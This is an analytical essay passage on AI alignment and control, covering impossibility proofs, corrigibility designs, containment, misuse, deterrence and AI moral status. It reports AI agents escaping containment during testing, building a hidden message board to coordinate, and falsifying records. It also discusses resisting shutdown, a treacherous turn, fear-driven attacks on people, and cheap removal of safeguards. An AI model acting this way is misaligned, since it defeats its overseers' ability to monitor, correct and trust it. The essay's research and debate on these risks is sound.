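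Their objection would apply less to Aguirre's caps, because these would limit both the training and the use of powerful models. However, a cap on training would weaken if researchers kept finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and METR's finding suggests this could happen quickly. Governments would then have to keep lowering the cap, or also restrict the computing power companies use for experiments.

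## If superintelligence cannot be controlled, can it still be aligned?

Caps on computing power make the most sense as a way to gain time until people know how to handle a superintelligence. Some researchers argue that more time wouldn't help, because nobody could ever control one.

The answer depends on what "control" means. Bostrom's control problem includes giving the AI the right goals, so if nobody can solve it, nobody can ensure that a superintelligence is aligned. Russell's version requires humans to stay in control, and a superintelligence might escape that control and still be aligned.

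### Is a superintelligence uncontrollable by definition?

Rudnick (2019) argues in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence. Here is the argument, shortened from ten steps to four:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who solves the control problem can limit what a superintelligence does.
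3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. A human who solved the control problem would therefore be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the first step.

The first step defines a superintelligence as more intelligent than every human. Given that definition, the third step amounts to saying that no human can limit a superintelligence. This is a separate claim, since "more intelligent than every human" doesn't mean "impossible for a human to limit", just as "stronger than every human" doesn't mean "impossible for a human to cage". The third step therefore very nearly assumes the conclusion, although the definition doesn't.

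Rudnick knows that less intelligent things sometimes control more intelligent ones. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant climb a tree and bite down on a leaf, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body and infects other ants. Rudnick therefore applies the third step only to superintelligence, and admits that nobody really knows why superintelligence should be different. The main support is a comparison with chess. The only way to beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game is to be at least as good at chess, and Rudnick thinks controlling a superintelligence is the same kind of contest, with the laws of physics as its only rules.

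But developers can give themselves advantages that would be unfair in a game. They choose the AI's hardware, training and connections before it starts to act. Rudnick says a person might beat AlphaZero by taking days over each move or getting help from a stronger computer, and counts both as cheating. Developers could do something similar without breaking any law of physics. Their advantages may still be too small, but we can't establish that by definition alone.

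Rudnick also considers two ways a superintelligence might accept limits. Developers could give an AI a goal while it is only as intelligent as a person, and it might keep that goal as it improves itself. Or the AI might agree to a limit that people suggest. Rudnick accepts that both are logically possible but calls them "insignificant" control. "Significant" control has to last as long as the AI does, and either limit could end if the AI changed its mind or a cosmic ray altered its memory.

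Even if this reply is right, most of what matters for alignment remains possible. A superintelligence could still have good goals and keep them, though people could not guarantee that it would. Engineers can also make accidents such as cosmic ray strikes much less likely to matter, for example by storing extra data that lets a computer detect and correct errors.

### The halting problem

Suppose people try to contain a superintelligence with a checker that lets a program run only if the program won't harm anyone. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves mathematically that no checker can reach a correct verdict on every possible program, and bases its argument on this theorem.

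Their proof relies on a 1936 result by Turing about the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually halt or run forever on a given input. Turing proved that no general method can answer this for every program and every input.

Now consider a program that runs another program and then does something harmful:

```
halt_harm(program, input):
    run program on input
    harm_humans()
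```

The other program runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself. The computer reaches `harm_humans()` only if the other program halts. So `halt_harm` harms people if the other program halts, and harms nobody if it runs forever. Anyone with a perfect harm checker, `will_harm`, could therefore use it to solve the halting problem:

```
halts(program, input):
    return will_harm(halt_harm, (program, input))
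```

Turing proved that a perfect `halts` can't exist, so a perfect `will_harm` can't exist either.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program on any input. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, questions this step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that the theorem is about a method that works for every program, whereas developers need to check one particular program. No method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Developers could also design a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER accepts that an AI's behaviour might still be too complicated to predict in practice.

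Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that engineers can prove some programs correct, such as those used for train scheduling, but only by restricting what the programs and their inputs can be. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics and climate change couldn't work under such restrictions. This may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that their theorem doesn't prove. They also accept that an imperfect checker could have an arbitrarily small, nonzero error rate.

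A checker could also block every program that it can't prove harmless. It would block some harmless programs, but it would never let a harmful one through.

### What a gatekeeper can guarantee

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies such a gatekeeper in more detail. An AI assistant writes small programs, and the gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. Suppose the only rule is that a program must never open a safe. Anyone who watches a program that breaks the rule for long enough will see it open the safe. But a program that hasn't opened the safe after a thousand steps may still do so on the next one. The gatekeeper can therefore eventually confirm every violation, but no method can confirm, for every program that obeys the rule, that it does so.

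One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The program is therefore safe if the conjecture is true, but as of November 2026 nobody had proved it. The program passes a test of a million steps, but it could still open the safe later.

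A time limit makes every program checkable, because the gatekeeper only has to determine what the program does before the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must take nearly the whole limit to check some programs. If the limit were a year, checking a program could take about as long as running it.

In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, these difficulties were rare. They mostly arise when someone writes a program to defeat the checker, for example one that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A hostile superintelligence might well write such programs, while a benevolent one could write programs that are easy to check and explain why they are safe. So the theorem is a more serious problem for containing a hostile AI than for building a benevolent one.

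### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't have both complete control and complete safety. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it uses common sense and stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder of the road.
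- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the nearest rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It takes the passenger to the gym, because it thinks a workout would do them good.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" can obey only by disobeying, so no AI can follow every order. This is true, but a taxi driver couldn't follow that order either, and passengers still decide where the taxi goes. People who want to stop a superintelligence need it to obey the order to stop, which involves no paradox.

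Under delegated control, the AI is in charge. Yampolskiy thinks this would also be unsafe, because an AI that followed a plan such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition might act on values that aren't ours. He argues that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from us, or it would be of little use. But an adviser that shares our values can still be useful because it knows more. A patient and a doctor may both want the patient to recover, and the patient still benefits from the doctor's advice.

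Yampolskiy regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. A self-driving car told to stop might assume that the passenger needs a toilet when the passenger has just seen a child run into the road. Stopping immediately would then be safer, so a car trying to do what the passenger wants would need to detect when it should obey the order without interpreting it.

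Yampolskiy's better argument is about the people who give the orders. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of impossibility arguments, defines control as the ability to make another system bring about what one wants, but adds that this isn't enough for safety because people often make unsafe choices. A car that obeys every order will drive into a crowd if someone tells it to, and a car that refuses is not completely under that person's control. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both".

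Safety and control do conflict, but this is a problem only for people who insist on having both in full. A car that refuses to hit pedestrians but otherwise goes where the passenger asks is safer than one that always obeys, and it takes away little control that most people would want. Yampolskiy's proof is explicitly about achieving safety and control with 100 percent certainty, which he thinks is necessary when humanity's survival is at stake. But a measure that cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 0.1 percent would be extremely valuable, even though it wouldn't guarantee survival.

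### Do these arguments apply to alignment?

The "Disobey!" paradox doesn't apply to an AI that is aligned in Christiano's sense, because it could ask what its operator meant. The halting problem still limits our ability to check whether an AI is aligned, but not our ability to build one that is. Pérez-Acle's number-searching program may be safe even though nobody can prove it, and an AI could likewise be aligned without anyone being able to prove it.

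*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can determine, for every possible AI, whether all its outputs meet a given standard. It concludes that developers should build AI from parts already proved safe, instead of checking a finished system whose design they don't understand.

They also recommend building AI that always halts after a limited number of steps. If its inputs are limited to *L* bits, developers could in principle check every answer it could give, but they would have to check 2^*L* inputs. For a 300-bit message, which is fewer than 40 letters, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

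Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to check each answer as the AI produces it and replace any unacceptable answer with a harmless one. This works for any AI that halts, but developers would have to write the program that checks the answers. If the AI proposes a new drug, the program has to determine whether the drug is safe. To write it, developers would have to define good behaviour precisely, which is one of the hardest parts of alignment.

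Later work has found similar limits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no universal procedure for certifying highly expressive AI can do all three of the following: always be right, cover every system and finish in a practical amount of time. A regulator could still give up covering every system and refuse to approve any that the procedure couldn't certify. Whether any useful superintelligence would pass is unknown.

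*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews several of these results. One is a proof by Ayushi Agarwal that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for simple neural networks, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Agarwal also proves that no general method exists for systems that can run any program. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that people may be able to solve narrow alignment problems, but he thinks the worst case is the right one to consider for a general guarantee.

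Some researchers hope to guarantee that an AI is safe by giving a verifier a mathematical model of the world and a precise description of what counts as safe. Großmann replies that the guarantee would be only as good as the model and the description. If the model left out a way a chemical could reach the water supply, for example, a correct proof that the AI was safe would not rule out that danger.

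He also argues that AI that is almost always aligned may not be good enough, because rare failures add up. If an AI had a one-in-a-million chance of failing with each use, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses would be about 63 percent. This is a good reason to want very low error rates, though it matters a great deal whether a failure means a bad answer or a catastrophe.

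### A proof of corrigibility

Other researchers have tried to prove that a particular design would accept correction. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five separate goals, in order of priority:

1. wait for human approval before acting
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid actions that are hard to reverse
5. do the task.

Each goal has a weight, from *w*₁ for the first to *w*₅ for the last. The AI scores +1 on the first goal if it waits and −1 if it acts without approval, so acting costs it 2*w*₁. Suppose the task is worth at most *B* to it and at least −*B*. By acting without approval, it could gain at most 2*w*₃ from the third goal, *w*₄ from the fourth and 2*Bw*₅ from the task. Nayebi therefore requires that

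*w*₁ > *w*₃ + ½*w*₄ + *Bw*₅.

If this holds, no task is valuable enough for the AI to skip approval. The AI in the off-switch game deferred only if it thought people's judgement was good enough, but this one would defer even to people who often made mistakes. Nayebi also proves that if the AI learns its goals slightly wrong, the chance that it breaks one of the safety rules remains limited.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An AI can wait for approval every time and still do more harm than good, because people may approve harmful actions. Conversely, a benevolent AI can refuse shutdown. To show that his design would be beneficial, Nayebi has to assume that shutdown itself does no harm on average, and that people switch the AI off whenever they should expect its action to be worse than shutdown. People could hardly do that if they couldn't understand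 what a superintelligence was proposing.

The proof is about an AI that already has these five goals. Developers would still have to instil them and check whether they had succeeded. Nayebi also uses the halting problem to prove that if a hacker changes the AI's goals, no method can determine in every case whether the altered AI will ever misbehave. Checking only a limited number of steps is practical, but it couldn't rule out a later treacherous turn.

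### Would a superintelligence restrain itself?

A superintelligence that wanted to improve itself might face its own control problem. Gans (2017) uses this idea in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* to argue that an AI that wants only paperclips might choose not to seize power.

The economist Gans describes a "jungle" economy in which the strong can take whatever the weak have. In this economy, someone who switches on an AI has a control problem if the AI has different interests, wants more resources than that person and everyone weaker hold, and is or will become more powerful than that person.

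Suppose the paperclip AI starts with no power and could gain it by creating a second AI that specialises in acquiring power. The second AI would become stronger than the first and could take all its resources, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the second one on. It can safely create an AI that only does research, because that AI can't take anything by force. The paperclip AI would then have to get its resources through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence couldn't make people worse off.

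The argument assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specific goals, and that it can gain power only by creating one that specialises in power. If an AI could instead become more powerful while keeping its original goal, no successor would threaten it. Gans acknowledges that the danger would then return.

Gans also has to assume that a superintelligence couldn't align its successor. He argues that it might fail because the second AI might never be sure that it had gathered enough power, and so might keep resources that the first AI wanted for paperclips. But if a superintelligence did solve this problem, it could create a powerful and loyal successor and would lose its reason for restraint. People, who had been unable to align the first AI, would then be in danger.

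Even if Gans is right, his result covers only some of the risks. A reckless person could build the power-seeking AI directly. People could also give a paperclip AI power, so that it wouldn't need to seize any. And Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment suggests that voluntary trade doesn't protect people who have nothing left to sell.

### Is it reasonable to expect a solution?

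In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) accepts that nobody has solved the control problem but thinks we should expect a solution. He compares it to building an electric car that can travel 600 kilometres on one charge. Perhaps nobody could do this in 2016, but engineers knew roughly how to make better batteries. He contrasts this kind of problem with bringing a live *Tyrannosaurus* back from the Cretaceous, which nobody had any idea how to do.

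Agar thinks Bostrom shows only that we could do little to stop a superintelligence if it decided to wipe us out, not that it is likely to decide this. Agar expects AI to become a capable agent gradually, so the first AIs with bad goals will be clumsy. For example, if a computer meant to study cancer decided to cause it instead, it might start advising people to smoke and use sunbeds. Its developers would notice and could correct its goals, much as parents correct a child's behaviour. Agar also expects many AIs of varying ability to keep each other in check.

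Events since then partly support Agar. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that got around restrictions in 2026 gave developers some of the early warnings he predicted. But if an AI has learned to hide its goals, developers can't measure its alignment the way battery engineers can measure how far a car travels. More capable AI could help with this, as Agar hopes, but only if people can trust its help.

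Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, as saying he would feel relaxed about solving the problem eventually if humanity had 200 years and no penalty for failing. So Yudkowsky and Agar disagree less about whether a solution exists than about how many attempts people will get.

A proof that alignment is impossible could be useful. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Christiano says such a proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous AI, since nobody wants to build an unaligned AI.

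## Which term describes the risk better, and what do both leave out?

Nobody has proved that a superintelligence would be impossible to align or control, so people still have to decide what to work on first. The name they use for the problem can affect that decision. "Alignment" draws attention to an AI's goals, and "control" to what people could do if those goals were wrong.

### The case for "alignment"

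MIRI disliked the name "control problem" partly because it sounds adversarial. MIRI compared an advanced AI to a rocket, which its builders have to point in some direction. "Alignment" suggests pointing the rocket the right way, while "control" suggests that it already points the wrong way and people have to wrestle with it.

This comparison suits a superintelligence better than weaker AI. Developers can retrain a badly behaved chatbot or switch it off. They probably couldn't force either on a superintelligence, so they need to give it the right goals before launch. But rockets also carry guidance systems that correct their course in flight, because nobody can aim them accurately enough from the ground. A superintelligence would also need correcting after launch, which would work only if it accepted the corrections.

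A more direct argument for "alignment" is AISafety.info's point that people need an uncontrollable superintelligence to be on their side. Let *h* be the chance that a superintelligence has hostile goals, and *f* the chance that people fail to contain it if it does. The chance of disaster is then *h* × *f*. If *h* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.99, the chance of disaster is 19.8 percent. Lowering *f* to 0.9 through better containment would reduce it to 18 percent, while halving *h* through work on the AI's goals would reduce it to 9.9 percent.

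The formula alone doesn't favour alignment, since halving *f* would help just as much. The argument depends on *f* staying close to 1 whatever people do, which is plausible for a superintelligence but much less plausible for an AI that people can still outwit. The formula also counts only hostile AIs. A well-meaning AI could make a terrible mistake, and people would then want to be able to stop it.

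MIRI also thought that building an AI and making it good were the same task. Keeping a bridge from falling down is part of designing it, so engineers don't consult a separate theory of "bridge safety" afterward. AI companies, however, work in two stages, first training a model on human writing and then training it to behave well. This may be good enough for a chatbot, but a model that became superintelligent during the first stage might have goals of its own by the second and resist having them changed. Even so, good bridge engineers also post weight limits and close a bridge when cracks appear.

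A practical drawback of "alignment" is that people now also use it for much smaller problems. Carlsmith (2025) had to specify in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* that he meant the version of the problem with the highest stakes. An image generator that draws a hand with six fingers is misaligned in the sense that it doesn't do what its user wants. People may call a chatbot aligned because it is polite and refuses to write insults, but a superintelligence could do both while it waited for a chance to seize power.

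Yudkowsky and some others have jokingly proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a name that would be harder to dilute. AISafety.info illustrates this dilution with a US Senate hearing at which Senator Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. A different name might not have helped, since the meaning of "control" has changed too.

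### The case for "control"

Critics of "alignment" point out that people disagree about values, so there may be nothing suitable to align a superintelligence with. In one informal Twitter poll, about 70 percent of respondents didn't want an AI aligned with utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. The critic who ran the poll believed most of the voters were effective altruists or people with similar views, many of whom are utilitarians. He guessed that more than a quarter of the utilitarians had voted no.

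A poll of one person's followers is weak evidence of what the public thinks. But it illustrates that someone can believe a moral theory and still not want a superintelligence to act on it without limit, perhaps because the theory might be wrong. The critic concluded that humanity keeping control of its future matters more than AI having any particular values.

Others in the same discussion doubted that aligning AI with "human values" would be good. Those values have allowed war and slavery, and people still make billions of animals suffer every year. An AI that preserved the values of 1750 might have kept slavery going forever. People ended it partly because they could still change their minds and their laws.

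This is a good argument against giving an AI a fixed list of values, but few alignment researchers want to do that. An AI aligned in Christiano's sense can adapt when its operator's views change. Control doesn't remove the disagreement either, because somebody still has to decide what orders to give. If a dictator controls the AI, others may be unable to correct the dictator's mistakes.

Control can let people recover from a bad choice of goal. If an AI is capable but not superintelligent, people can keep this option by holding on to backups, passwords and power switches. A superintelligence could probably get around all of these, so people would keep the option only if its goals led it to allow this. Even with a working off switch, people would still have to notice that the goal was bad.

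The case for "control" better describes what people should want from a superintelligence, though the case for "alignment" is better on how they might get it. An AI that helps people correct it would satisfy both.

### Should containment come first?

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind, is the best-known advocate of putting control first. He calls this "containment", a word he used in 2023 to mean the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a whole technology. He thought containment in this sense was probably impossible, but that humanity needed it to survive.

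*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) applies the word "contain" to AI systems themselves. To contain a system is to "secure and control" it, and to align it is to make it care enough about people not to harm them. Because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, people would have to do both "constantly, in perpetuity". Every company and government would have to succeed, not just the most careful ones. Suleyman writes that he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how to do this.

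In January 2026, Mustafa Suleyman urged the industry to put containment ahead of alignment, according to LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development*. Carlsmith's plan to study AIs on safe inputs gives a sensible reason for this order, because the plan depends on limiting what the AIs can do.

Containment is already difficult with weaker AI. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face that summer. Each agent was supposedly sealed in its own container, but they built a message board inside a store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They also falsified records to hide what they had done. Developers can learn from this and build better containers. But if agents far below superintelligence can get out, "containment first" is more a reason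 not to build a superintelligence yet than a plan for building one safely.

Suleyman partly accepts this, because he instead wants to build systems that mostly specialise in one field and have limited autonomy. His main example is medicine. On difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a Microsoft system scored 85 percent, compared with about 20 percent for the best doctors. Suleyman expects such systems to be easier to contain and align because they are narrower.

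This would avoid much of the problem without solving it. A system that is brilliant only at diagnosis is no more a superintelligence than Deep Blue was. The first use on Suleyman's list is harder to reconcile with this approach. He wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be productive, supports them emotionally, and pushes back when that is in their interest. Such a companion would need to understand nearly everything its user does, so it could hardly be narrow.

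### Many AIs, each serving its owner

"Alignment" and "control" both usually describe a relationship between an AI and the people it answers to. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a society could be unsafe even if each of these relationships went well. He has described companies run by AI that trade more and more with each other, until they use up resources that people need to live.

A smaller example shows how this could happen without any AI betraying its owner. Ten companies fish in the same bay, and each has an AI adviser that faithfully serves it. An extra boat brings its owner fish worth 5 but reduces every company's catch by 1, including the owner's. The owner gains a net 4, so every adviser recommends buying a boat. When all ten companies buy one, each gains 5 from its own boat but loses 10 from the ten boats combined, leaving it 5 worse off than before.

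The natural reply is that a superintelligent adviser would foresee the overfishing. Each owner would rather have a fishing limit than an overfished bay, so an AI that was trying to help would propose a limit, and it might also find a way to detect cheating. This reply becomes more convincing as AI becomes more capable.

But it works only for people who have an AI on their side and something to bargain with. The ten companies might agree on a limit that suits them and leaves nothing for villagers who fish from the shore. This could happen even if every AI were aligned with its owner and every owner could switch theirs off. Nobody has to ask the villagers, much as in gradual disempowerment, and making the AIs more obedient or easier to switch off would not change that.

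### Power that anyone could use

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that people who worry about rogue AI are focusing on the wrong danger. For Nielsen, the fundamental issue is how much power an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would confer, whether people or machines use it.

His main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design and help release a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Such cults are rare, but Aum Shinrikyo, in Japan, had attracted more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. Police raids on the cult found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens because it lacked the skill to achieve its aims, and a superintelligence could provide that skill.

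An aligned AI might refuse to help, but Nielsen expects armies, some open-source developers and people who simply want the truth to build systems with fewer restrictions. He thinks they have the easier task, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, whereas people have to keep negotiating which truths are too dangerous to share. Removing restrictions can also be cheap. In a 2023 experiment he cites, researchers spent a few hundred dollars on further training for an open model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

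This gets worse as more people gain access to superintelligent advice. If ten million people had it and one in a million wanted to kill as many people as possible, about ten would try. It wouldn't help much if 99 percent of AI systems refused to assist them, because they would only need to find one that didn't.

Whether this could end civilisation depends partly on physics and biology. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that there may be some technology that is cheap and easy to make and could destroy humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". One candidate is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones, so immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria. Several scientists working towards mirror life stopped and published a warning. Nielsen suspects the hypothesis is true, but an acquaintance he greatly respects finds it extremely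 unlikely, and neither can prove their view.

Nielsen claims that alignment research may increase the danger. Companies can sell an AI more easily if it does what customers want, so the research brings in money and speeds up progress towards dangerous abilities. The market pays much less for preventing the spread of dangerous technologies, because that protects everyone but gives no company an advantage.

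The objection Nielsen takes most seriously is that people will deal with these dangers as they arise. Governments can regulate the machines that make DNA, require companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and watch groups that want to cause mass death. They would also have superintelligent help. Nielsen agrees that this will work for a while, but doubts institutions can keep up if abilities improve suddenly. Defence can also be much harder than attack, as it is with nuclear weapons.

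Alignment matters more to this defence than Nielsen allows. A government that used a superintelligence to design vaccines and look for plots would be relying on the superintelligence having good goals. If its goals were bad, the government would have given the most dangerous actor a reason to study pathogens. Nielsen's claim about speed also applies to some alignment research more than the rest. Training that makes a chatbot more agreeable helps a company sell it, but research into whether a superintelligence is hiding its goals may give the company reasons to delay a product.

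Still, Nielsen is right that solving either problem could leave this danger in place. A superintelligence that faithfully carried out a cultist's plan would meet both Bostrom's definition of control and Christiano's definition of alignment.

### Could attempts at control start a war?

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig has argued that the problem is mainly political. In his view, people and AIs will be able to harm each other, so they need a way to live together in peace. He also thinks that treating AI as a technology to be controlled could cause the catastrophe that control is supposed to prevent. In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025), he says that Bostrom, Russell and others have neglected the possibility that an AI would deliberately try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat.

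"Neglected" is too strong, since Bostrom's pi calculator already treats people as a threat. But Totschnig does add the case of an AI that attacks out of fear and might otherwise have accepted peace. The pi calculator would eventually have a use for people's atoms even if they left it alone.

Suppose an AI values peace at 10, attacking first at 4, and suffering an attack at 0. If it thinks people will attack it with probability *q*, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *q*), so attacking is better whenever *q* is above 0.6. An AI that put *q* at 0.3 would wait. If it then discovered that its developers had a secret plan to delete it, and raised *q* to 0.7, waiting would be worth only 3 and it would attack. People could reason in the same way about the AI, and each side's preparations would frighten the other.

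The danger is greatest while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. If a superintelligence were so secure that a human attack would barely hurt it, being attacked might be worth 9 to it instead of 0. Waiting would then be worth at least 9 whatever *q* was, and fear would give it no reason to strike first. But a new superintelligence might spend its first weeks in a few data centres that people could bomb, and that may be long enough for a war.

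Totschnig's approach would face a different difficulty if the AI were secure. Countries often keep the peace because each could hurt the other. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical reply to critics of an earlier paper, points out that deterrence requires roughly comparable powers and begins to fail when AI is vastly more powerful than people. A superintelligence might sign a treaty while it was vulnerable and ignore it afterwards. People could rely on the treaty only if the AI were disposed to keep its promises, and giving it that disposition is an alignment problem.

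Even so, Totschnig's argument has practical consequences for control. Developers who install an off switch could tell the AI when they would use it, and promise to store a copy of the AI instead of deleting it. This might make an AI that cares about its survival less afraid of shutdown. These measures would not restrain an AI whose goal was to turn the planet into computers.

### Would controlling or aligning an AI wrong it?

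The arguments so far treat an AI's interests as a source of danger. If AIs have experiences, or interests that matter for their own sake, keeping one in a sealed computer might also be cruel. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (2026), *Science Politics* columnist Dagomar Degroot goes further. He argues that humanity should also align itself with the needs of machines, and that exploiting capable AIs has disturbing echoes of colonialism, even if they can never think as people do.

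In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) try to say when control would become unacceptable. They call an AI a "subject" if it meets six conditions.

- It acts on goals.
- It recognises that others have beliefs and intentions.
- It can reflect on itself.
- It thinks independently and can develop moral norms of its own.
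- It remains the same individual over time.
- It has direct knowledge of its own mental states, as people know that they are in pain without looking for evidence.

Mossakowski and Grass acknowledge that nobody can check the last condition from outside. They suggest looking for indirect signs, such as how an AI handles moral dilemmas that its training didn't cover. They think the AI should have more protection when these signs are clearer.

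They propose treating such an AI somewhat like a child. People would gradually reduce their control as it matured, and eventually negotiate with it instead of constraining it. They think current training mostly teaches models to follow rules without understanding them, and that an AI that had internalized good norms would be more reliable. Like Totschnig, they worry that an AI might rebel against permanent control.

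The comparison with children leaves out that no child grows up able to overpower everyone else on Earth, which makes parenting fairly safe even though parents can't be sure how a child will turn out. An AI that sought power could also behave well until people had given up control, which is Bostrom's treacherous turn again. If people reduce their control step by step, they need to be able to tell a mature AI from one that is behaving well only until it can take power, and nobody yet knows how.

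Suleyman rejects the whole approach. He says that AIs are not conscious, that consciousness very likely depends on biology, and that an AI that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. He criticises Anthropic for training its model Claude on a document that says Claude's moral status is uncertain. Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status are a predictable result of this training and are not evidence of an inner life.

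He is right about the evidence, but an AI trained to deny that it has feelings would likewise deny them whether or not it had any. The Hugging Face attack also supports him less than he suggests. He asks readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if the agents had thought their makers were imprisoning them. Perhaps it would have been worse, but the agents escaped and deceived people to score well on a benchmark, without needing any grievance.

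Developers might avoid the conflict by not making AIs that can suffer. That would be the best outcome for both sides, since nobody would have to choose between safety and avoiding cruelty. In November 2026, Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman warned against trying to build conscious machines (Christopher, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO warns against trying to build conscious machines*). But he also says the science of consciousness isn't settled, so developers could make a conscious machine without trying to.

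Alignment raises its own moral problem, though it may look kinder than control because an AI that wants to help doesn't need to be confined. A reader of Suleyman's essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* objects, in a LessWrong post of the same title, to a companion that is much smarter than its user but has no goals apart from the user's desires. The reader thinks this would be horrible for both the user and the AI, even if the AI never went rogue.

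One answer is that designing an AI's goals doesn't override its wishes, because it had none before. Parents shape their children's wishes too. We would still condemn parents who raised a child to want only to serve them, but partly because that life would frustrate the child's other needs. An AI might have no other needs. It is much harder to say whether that would make its service harmless or only mean that its makers had done the damage earlier. Developers who are unsure could at least avoid creating millions of such AIs until there is a better answer.

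### What should a government ask for first?

In 2023, when Mustafa Suleyman ran Inflection AI, he wanted governments to license powerful AI, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). If a government does this and its regulator has to decide what a company must show before training a much more capable model, the answer will depend a good deal on how the regulator describes the problem.

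| The regulator's main concern | First requirement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Monitoring and shutdown work even if the AI tries to defeat them | The AI passes because it is waiting until it is stronger |
| Alignment | There is good evidence of what the AI is trying to do | A well-meaning AI makes a mistake and nobody can stop it |
| Many AIs (Critch) | The AI behaves well among other companies' AIs | One AI goes rogue on its own |
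| Power in anyone's hands (Nielsen) | Nobody can steal the model, and dangerous users can't get access | The company that holds the model can't control it |
| Peace with AI (Totschnig) | The company has made promises that the AI has reason to believe | The AI breaks its side of the bargain later |
| The AI's own interests | The company has looked for signs that the AI can suffer | The AI's training has hidden or imitated the signs |

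For the AI of late 2026, control is a good place for the regulator to start, because an inspector can try to break a monitoring system and see whether it holds. Nobody has an equally good test of an AI's goals, so a rule requiring one would either stop all development or encourage companies to present good behaviour as proof of good goals.

A shutdown test would reveal much less about a superintelligence, because the AI could cooperate during the test and resist shutdown later. Without good evidence about the AI's goals, the regulator would have to refuse to let anyone build it.

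Companies would also have to meet the rule before they trained and tested a dangerous model. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports that Suleyman has called containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out during testing, so a rule that applied only to release would have come too late. Suleyman also said that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", which is closer to what the regulator needs.

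A government that funds research could reasonably pay for work on evidence about an AI's goals now, even while the regulator's first demand is for better monitoring, because that evidence may take longest to obtain. Some of Nielsen's priorities also deserve early funding because their value doesn't depend on who is right about AI. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop a dangerous virus whether a cultist or a rogue AI placed the order.
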